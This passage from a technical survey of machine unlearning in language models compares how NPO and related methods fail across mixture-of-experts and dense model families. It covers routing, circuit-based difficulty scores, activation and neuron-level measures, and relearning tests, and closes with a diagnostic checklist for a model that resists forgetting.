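Suppose an expert handles 30% of the forget tokens and 3% of the retain tokens. The weight on retaining relative to forgetting in that expert is then a tenth of the retain weight λ. Raising λ tenfold would correct the balance in this expert but overprotect one that handles equal shares of both. In the WMDP experiments, the retain data was general Wikipedia text, which was routed to different experts from the biology and cybersecurity text.

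To correct the imbalance, their method, TRACE, updates only the experts that forget text activates unusually often and gives more weight to tokens from the retain set that pass through them. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0.230 on MMLU after unlearning. Restricting the updates to the chosen experts raised the score to 0.573, and reweighting the retain tokens added 0.009. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the restriction raised the score from 0.372 to 0.534, and reweighting added 0.021. Most of the benefit on WMDP therefore came from changing fewer weights, so these results support the routing explanation less strongly than the full method's scores suggest.

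Retain text from biology and cybersecurity also protected these models, about as well as TRACE did with general text. Using retain text from these fields can also make another model look resistant to unlearning. When Dang and colleagues used retain text from those fields with Zephyr, its biology accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.6%, after Adaptive RMU at layer 7.

*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes that unlearning can lower the forget loss without removing knowledge, by changing the router so that it sends questions to experts that lack the answer. *SEUF* (2024) had earlier tried to limit this problem by unlearning only the expert most associated with the forget text. Zhu and colleagues compared the experts chosen for retained text before and after unlearning, measuring overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. After NPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B,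 the overlap was 0.45, which means that a layer that picks eight experts per token would keep about five of them.

GRIP blocks router updates that would change the choice of experts on retained text. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it raised the overlap after NPO to 0.97 and accuracy on retained material from 0.48 to 0.62, while accuracy on the forget questions fell from 0.33 to 0.29. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues forced unlearned models to use their original experts. Forget accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.37 without GRIP and from 0.24 to 0.27 with it, so some of the knowledge had survived in experts the router no longer chose.

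The router's weights are only part of the cause. When Zhu and colleagues froze them during unlearning with RMU, the overlap rose only from 0.43 to 0.57, and accuracy on retained material stayed low, at 0.32 compared with 0.35. Changes in earlier layers still altered the router's input and therefore the choice of experts.

This evidence does not establish that mixture-of-experts models are harder to unlearn than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Zhu and colleagues take their dense baseline from earlier papers on other models, and Xie and colleagues include no dense model. The results also depend on when unlearning stops. On the MUSE benchmark, Zhu and colleagues ran NPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B until forgetting reached a chosen level, and the score for retained knowledge ended at 12.6. In Xie and colleagues' NPO run, the same model forgot less and its score ended at 62.6,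 though the two teams may have used different parts of the benchmark.

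## Measurements inside the model that explain or predict failure

Forgetting scores measure whether a model still gives an answer, but not what unlearning changed inside it, so researchers have examined activations, gradients and internal pathways before, during and after unlearning. Few of these studies test NPO on several model families under the same conditions, so the measurements are more useful for distinguishing kinds of failure than for explaining why one family fails and another doesn't.

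### The pathways behind an answer

Some examples resist unlearning more than others even when the model, method and settings are the same. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for the reason in circuits, the connections inside a model that contribute most to a prediction. Each connection, or edge, runs from one component, such as an attention head or a layer's feed-forward block, to a later one. Their score, circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD), takes four steps:

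1. Run trial unlearning, using gradient ascent with a retain loss, and search for two small groups of examples: those whose loss rises most and those whose loss stays lowest. Repeat with five seeds and keep only the examples that turn up every time.
2. Find the circuit for each group in the original model. To estimate an edge's importance, multiply the change in the earlier component's output when the input is altered by the gradient of the prediction at the later component. The gradient is an average over several inputs between the original and the altered one.
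3. Find the circuit for the example to be scored, and record each possible edge as present (1) or absent (0).
4. Compare this record with the easy and hard reference circuits to get two similarities, s_easy and s_hard.

The score is then

CUD = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

An example with similarities of 0.9 to the easy circuit and 0.7 to the hard one scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. Scores near 0 predict easy unlearning, and scores near 1 predict hard unlearning.

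Cheng and colleagues tested the score by using it to choose new forget sets from TOFU, then ran each unlearning method on those sets with Llama-3.2-1B and unchanged settings. They measured forgetting as 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the answers in the forget set. Before unlearning, this value was 22.0.

| Forget set | Forgetting under NPO | Retained knowledge under NPO | Average forgetting, four methods |
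|---|---|---|---|
| Easy by CUD | 57.9 | 77.5 | 61.1 |
| Standard forget10 | 54.0 | 76.2 | 57.8 |
| Hard by CUD | 35.7 | 72.8 | 43.7 |

NPO removed much less from the hard set and did more damage to retained knowledge. The same small Llama model can therefore appear easy or hard to make unlearn, depending on which examples are chosen.

The test is predictive in one sense, because the team computed the scores before the runs it evaluated. However, the reference circuits came from trial unlearning on the same benchmark, and the paper doesn't say whether the new forget sets excluded the examples behind those circuits. It also gives one starting score for all three sets, so the hard set may simply have been better memorized. It is also unclear which models the runs started from, because the appendix lists checkpoints that had already undergone each method on forget10.

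The evidence about the pathways is only correlational. Circuits for easy examples more often contained edges between early layers, while those for hard examples more often contained edges between later layers or directly to the output. For example, the edge from the feed-forward block of layer 2 to that of layer 6 appeared in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones, while the edge from layer 9's block to the output appeared in 20.0% of easy circuits and 36.0% of hard ones. Hard circuits also shared fewer edges with one another, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the information is spread out and redundant.

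Every listed edge occurs in both groups, but at different frequencies. Nobody cut the late edges to see whether hard examples became easier to unlearn. Sentence length does not explain the CUD scores (correlation −0.02). CUD had a correlation of −0.27 with an older difficulty score, which measures how little an answer's probability changes when the weights are slightly disturbed. Both scores are supposed to rise with difficulty, so the negative correlation means they tend slightly to disagree about which examples are hard.

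CUD separated easy from hard examples by similar amounts in GPT-2 and in a Llama 3 model that recommended films. Forgetting was lower on the hard set than on the standard set, by 20.4 points in GPT-2 and 19.9 points in Llama 3. This suggests that CUD works in more than one architecture. To show that a resistant family uses later pathways than other families, researchers would need to compare circuits for the same facts in, say, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

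### Where the updates lead

NPO tells a model which answer to avoid without supplying a replacement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, test whether such training nevertheless moves steadily towards particular new answers. They first let the final model answer a set of held-out questions. These answers are the endpoints. The team then returns to each checkpoint saved during training and computes

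endpoint score = (gradient of the ordinary loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of the unlearning loss)

A positive score means a small unlearning step from that checkpoint would make the final answers more probable. The calculation has the same form as the G-effect, with the model's own final answers as the data.

The NPO experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, each trained on forget05 for 70 steps with a checkpoint saved every 10 steps. The scores, averaged over three runs, were positive at every checkpoint in both models. NPO therefore seems to push a model towards its eventual replacement answers throughout training, even though the loss does not include them.

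However, the average score is almost guaranteed to be positive, because the final model gives its own answers a high probability, and in a run with only one loss, the training steps together must have produced that high probability. The informative result is that the score stayed positive from checkpoint to checkpoint. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the final answers. A run that ends in "always always always" could have positive scores throughout, so a user of this method has to read the final answers as well.

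The study includes Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but it probes NPO only on the two Llamas, so it can't be used to compare families under NPO. The nearest comparison is for DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. In both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, the part of the loss that lowers probabilities at first pushed the model away from its final answers to a new set of prompts, and later pushed it towards them.

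For prompts like those in training, the same part of the loss had no clear effect of this kind in Pythia. Adding a second loss can evidently change the effect of the first, so the NPO scores may not apply to runs with a retain loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues compute a separate score for each of the two parts of DPO, and the same could be done for the forget and retain losses in a model that resists unlearning.

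### Features that return after more training

When a model has lost an answer, the internal features that produced it may still be there. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compare three versions of a model: the original, the unlearned one, and the unlearned one after a short period of further training, which they call relearning. They feed the same texts to each version, record the activations at every layer, and compute four measures:

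- Principal-component similarity. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The measure is the cosine of the angle between that direction in the original and in the changed model, so 1 means that it has not turned.
- Principal-component shift. This is the movement of the average activation within the plane of the original model's two main directions. The mean PCA distance averages its length over all layers.
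- Centered kernel alignment (CKA). It compares which texts have similar activations in the two models, and runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for matching ones.
- Fisher information. This is the average squared gradient for each weight, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

The clearest results come from 01.AI's Yi-6B model. Researchers used gradient ascent to process 100 successive requests for the model to forget academic abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% at the start.

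| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^−6 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 5 × 10^−6 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 3 × 10^−5 | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

All three runs also ruined accuracy on the retain set, so each would count as a collapse by the usual scores. Relearning restored the first two models almost completely but barely helped the third. The PCA distance already separated the third model from the first two before any relearning.

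Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple expansion. A small change to the last few layers can shift the output probabilities a lot while leaving earlier features intact. Larger changes in many layers also interact, and brief training cannot undo their combined effect.

NPO without a retain loss had a similar range of effects on the same model. At a learning rate of 3 × 10^−6, forget accuracy hardly changed, at 78.3%. At 5 × 10^−6, forget accuracy fell to 51.0% and retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.3%, but relearning fully restored both. At 3 × 10^−5, both fell to about 38%, and relearning restored them only to 57.0% and 45.6%, respectively. The same Yi model can thus appear resistant, reversibly damaged or permanently damaged, depending on the learning rate.

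Recovery in these runs does not by itself show that the information survived unlearning, because the relearning used the forget set itself. A model that never had the information could also learn it from that data, and some relearned models scored higher than the original. Recovery after training on unrelated text would be stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues' labels are also not always right. They call NPO's effect after six requests at 3 × 10^−5 mild and easily reversible, but relearning did not raise forget accuracy, which was 71.6% before and 71.2% after.

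No single PCA distance separates hidden information from lost information. When a method updated only the most influential weights of Yi-6B, the distance was 11.8 and relearning produced weak recovery, from 37.8% to 46.9%. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the distance was similar, at 11.5, but recovery was full. The relearning data also differed, since the selective method's test used half of the retain set and no forget examples. A cut-off therefore applies only to the unlearning method and relearning procedure used to set it.

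It is also unlikely to hold across families, because PCA distance depends on the scale of each model's activations. Dividing the distance by the typical length of each model's activation vectors would make the comparison fairer.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems and reported the same broad link between internal change and recovery. Qwen and Yi had different material to forget, so comparing them cannot show whether Qwen's features are more durable than Yi's. When the team applied the selective method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, they found that the families differed in their sensitivity to the settings, which fits the earlier evidence from shared learning rates.

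### Attention to the key words of a question

A measurement that needs no access to activations starts from the prompt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, remove one token of a question at a time and measure how much the answer's probability changes:

contribution of a token = average log-probability of the answer with the full question − the same without that token

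The key words are the tokens with the largest positive contributions. The team finds them before and after unlearning and counts the model's focus as correct if the two sets overlap enough. In one example, a model correctly gave 6.5% as a pay rise for health workers in Scotland before unlearning but said 7% afterwards, and words such as "rise" and "Scotland" no longer contributed the way they had.

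The study covers Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. For two versions of NPO, one with an ordinary retain loss and one that penalises changed predictions on the retain set, the focus stayed correct in the following shares of cases:

| Material | Ordinary retain loss: answer kept / lost | Penalty on changes: answer kept / lost |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 81.1% / 24.0% | 74.4% / 45.5% |
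| Harry Potter books | 33.3% / 23.5% | 50.0% / 33.3% |
| Hazardous biology | 20.6% / 12.0% | 18.9% / 10.9% |

Models kept their old focus more often when they kept the answer. The difference was large for news and small for biology, where the multiple-choice format gives the model other cues. The figures are broken down by method and material but not by the three models, so they don't show whether Qwen and Llama lose focus differently.

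They also do not show that a change of focus caused the forgetting. After unlearning, contributions are computed for whatever the model now answers, so the words that support "7%" may differ from those that support "6.5%" simply because the answers differ. Computing contributions to the original answer both before and after unlearning would remove this problem. Moreover, on the biology questions, models usually changed their focus even when they still answered correctly.

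In a follow-up test, the team drew the models' attention back to the key words without changing any weights. On average over six methods, this recovered about 51% of the lost answers about news and 31% of those about the books. The recovered answers had evidently been suppressed, at least in part. But the test tried several combinations of key words for each question, so the models had more chances to guess correctly. The same test on a retain-only model would show how many recoveries to expect from guessing.

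### Neurons that hide an answer

Suppression should also leave traces in individual neurons. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, calculate how much each neuron supports or opposes an answer:

influence = the neuron's activation × the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation

If unlearning erases a fact, the positive influences of the neurons behind it should shrink, but if it only hides the fact, those influences may remain while other neurons begin to suppress the answer. These suppressing neurons are called spurious unlearning neurons.

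In an experiment with facts about celebrities, the negative influences grew more than the positive ones shrank under the methods tested, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. Yang and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly hide knowledge. However, the comparison is somewhat lopsided because the team does not count any fall in positive influence below zero, while negative influence can grow without limit. The share of the original positive influence that disappeared would measure erasure more directly.

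A drop in positive influence could also come from the answer's low probability alone. The formula uses the gradient of a probability, which equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so influences of both signs tend to shrink when an answer becomes improbable. Growth in negative influence is harder to explain this way and is the stronger part of the evidence.

Yang and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further and measured how much of the unlearned knowledge returned. They trained on either a small part of the forget set, testing on the remaining questions, or 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives accuracy for NPO.

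| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| After NPO | 0% | 0% |
| After training on 10% of the forget set | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| After training on 30% of the forget set | 18.8% | 47.9% |
| After training on ordinary instructions | 18.6% | 18.2% |

NPO seemed to work equally well on both models, but Qwen recovered much more in one of the three tests. Since the other two tests gave similar results for both models, this is weak evidence of a family difference. The tests also seem to have been small, because one score elsewhere in the same results, 4.76%, matches 1 correct answer out of 21.

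The paper's own method, SSIUU, provides evidence beyond correlation by adding a penalty to gradient ascent with a retain loss, which limits the growth of negative influences. After training on 10% of the forget set, Llama recovered 14.8% with the penalty and 48.1% without it, while Qwen recovered 4.8% and 27.8%. Limiting the influence of opposing neurons thus made forgetting more durable in both families. The advantage over NPO on Llama was only 3.5 points, so NPO may hide less knowledge than gradient ascent does, or the penalty may help mainly when added to gradient ascent.

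### Activation fragmentation

Most of the measures above need a copy of the model from before unlearning. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose one that does not. For each question and answer about a subject, they write a second version with invented names, replacing "Hogwarts" with "Crystal Academy", for example. They average the hidden states over each text and subtract the second average from the first. The difference should reflect what the model associates with the real names.

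The hypothesis is that these differences point in similar directions when a model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't. To measure the scatter, the team divides the differences into ten batches, finds the average direction of each batch, and computes the mean squared distance between those directions. The result is 0 when all the directions agree and 2 when they are at right angles to one another.

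The team compared Harry Potter, which the models know, with TOFU's invented authors, whom they don't. These are the scatter scores at layer 18 for five of the ten models:

| Model | Harry Potter | Invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Scatter was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models, but the difference was almost zero in Qwen2.5-14B. A cut-off of 1.0, which would work for the two Llamas, would classify both Qwen2.5 models as not knowing Harry Potter. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered 25% of the questions correctly, twice as many as Llama-2-7B. A related measure, based on squared cosines, ranked the two subjects in the wrong order for both Qwen2.5 models at this layer. Peleg and colleagues report the right order for all ten models when they choose the layer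 that best separates the two subjects.

The subjects may also differ for a simpler reason. The Harry Potter questions share a few names, and the procedure always replaces each name in the same way, so their differences should point in similar directions regardless of what the model knows. The TOFU questions are about many unrelated authors. A hundred questions about one invented world would be a better example of a subject the model doesn't know.

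The team then unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare in three models. The table averages the results over the three subjects.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter before unlearning | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Scatter after gradient ascent | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Scatter after NPO | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Overlap with forget answers, before → after NPO | 0.124 → 0.109 | 0.081 → 0.125 | 0.095 → 0.164 |

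Gradient ascent brought the overlap with the forget answers to zero in all three models, but the scatter rose in the Llamas and fell in Qwen. Under the team's hypothesis, this means the subjects became less coherent inside the Llamas and more coherent inside Qwen. The meaning of this contrast between families in one experiment is uncertain, because the layer measured varied between runs and a damaged model may give similar activations for every text.

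Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B both reproduced more of the forget answers after unlearning with NPO, which could reflect resistance or a mistake in the loss. The NPO loss printed in the paper has the exponent −β where the definition has β, and minimising that version makes the forget answers more probable. If the code matches the printed formula, the increase is the expected result of training. These runs should therefore not count as evidence that Qwen resists NPO.

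Across about 45 unlearned models, greater scatter was associated with less recovery when Peleg and colleagues put related examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51), but it did not predict recovery in three other kinds of test. They also compared several versions of their measure with those of Xu and colleagues. The best fragmentation measure tracked recovery more closely than CKA in the test with examples, but CKA did better in a test that searches for effective prompts. The two were about equal in a third test, which alters activations directly, and neither was reliable in the fourth. A single internal score is therefore a poor substitute for testing several ways the information might return.

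### An order of checks for a model that will not forget

Someone whose model resists unlearning can start with checks that take little compute and measure the model's internals only if those checks don't identify the cause. For example, the model might be Qwen3-8B, and the fact to unlearn might be that Tomas Verhalen was born in Riga.

1. **Was the fact learned?** Before unlearning, ask for the birthplace in several new wordings, and ask a retain-only model the same questions. If Qwen does no better than the retain-only model, the fine-tuning failed to teach the fact, and a wrong answer after unlearning means nothing. If both models answer correctly, the fact may have been in the pretraining data or be easy to guess. If Qwen alone knows it, record the probability of "Riga" as well as the accuracy, because a near-certain token may respond slowly at first.

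2. **Did its probability move?** Plot the log-probability of the whole answer and of "Riga" separately, along with the NPO weight.
   - If nothing moves, the likely causes are a low learning rate, too few updates, a strong retain loss or the wrong chat template.
   - If the whole answer falls but "Riga" does not, the updates have gone into generic words. A loss with a separate weight for each token may help.
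   - If both fall a little and stop as the NPO weight approaches zero, β is probably too high for the length of the answer.
   - If the probability rises, the loss may have the wrong sign.
   - If "Riga" stays probable over a wide range of settings, heavy exposure in pretraining or a distributed circuit becomes a more plausible cause. CUD can then show whether the remaining examples resemble known hard ones.

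3. **Did the text stay fluent?** Read answers about Verhalen, about other authors and about general facts. Repeated words or nonsense everywhere point to a learning rate that is too high, too many updates or a weak retain loss, and an earlier checkpoint may be better. Fluent answers about Verhalen alongside lost knowledge of other authors suggest that the forget and retain gradients conflict. The G-effect can test this directly. If fluency and retained knowledge are intact, a poor forget quality needs another explanation, such as a mismatched retain-only model.

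4. **Does the fact survive in another form?** Ask for it as a sentence to complete and as a multiple-choice question, with and without the chat template, and test the model again after rounding its weights if that is how people will use it. If "Riga" returns in a new form, the model has suppressed the fact. Training on only one form of question is a likely cause, though form-dependent bias also appears with plain text. If "Riga" returns only without the template, the suppression depends on the template. If it returns only after rounding, the weight changes were probably too small to survive it.

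5. **Do the internal features return to their old state?** Compare the activations of the original model, the unlearned model and a copy of the unlearned model after brief training on unrelated text. Give the retain-only model the same training as a control.
   - Features that barely changed, or that quickly return along with the answer, point to a shallow change that hides the fact. Growing negative influences would support this.
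   - Features that stay changed while other abilities are also lost point to lasting damage from excessive updates.
   - If the features stay changed, other abilities survive and the fact returns no more readily than in the retain-only model, the evidence favours real forgetting. It applies only to the recovery tests that were tried.
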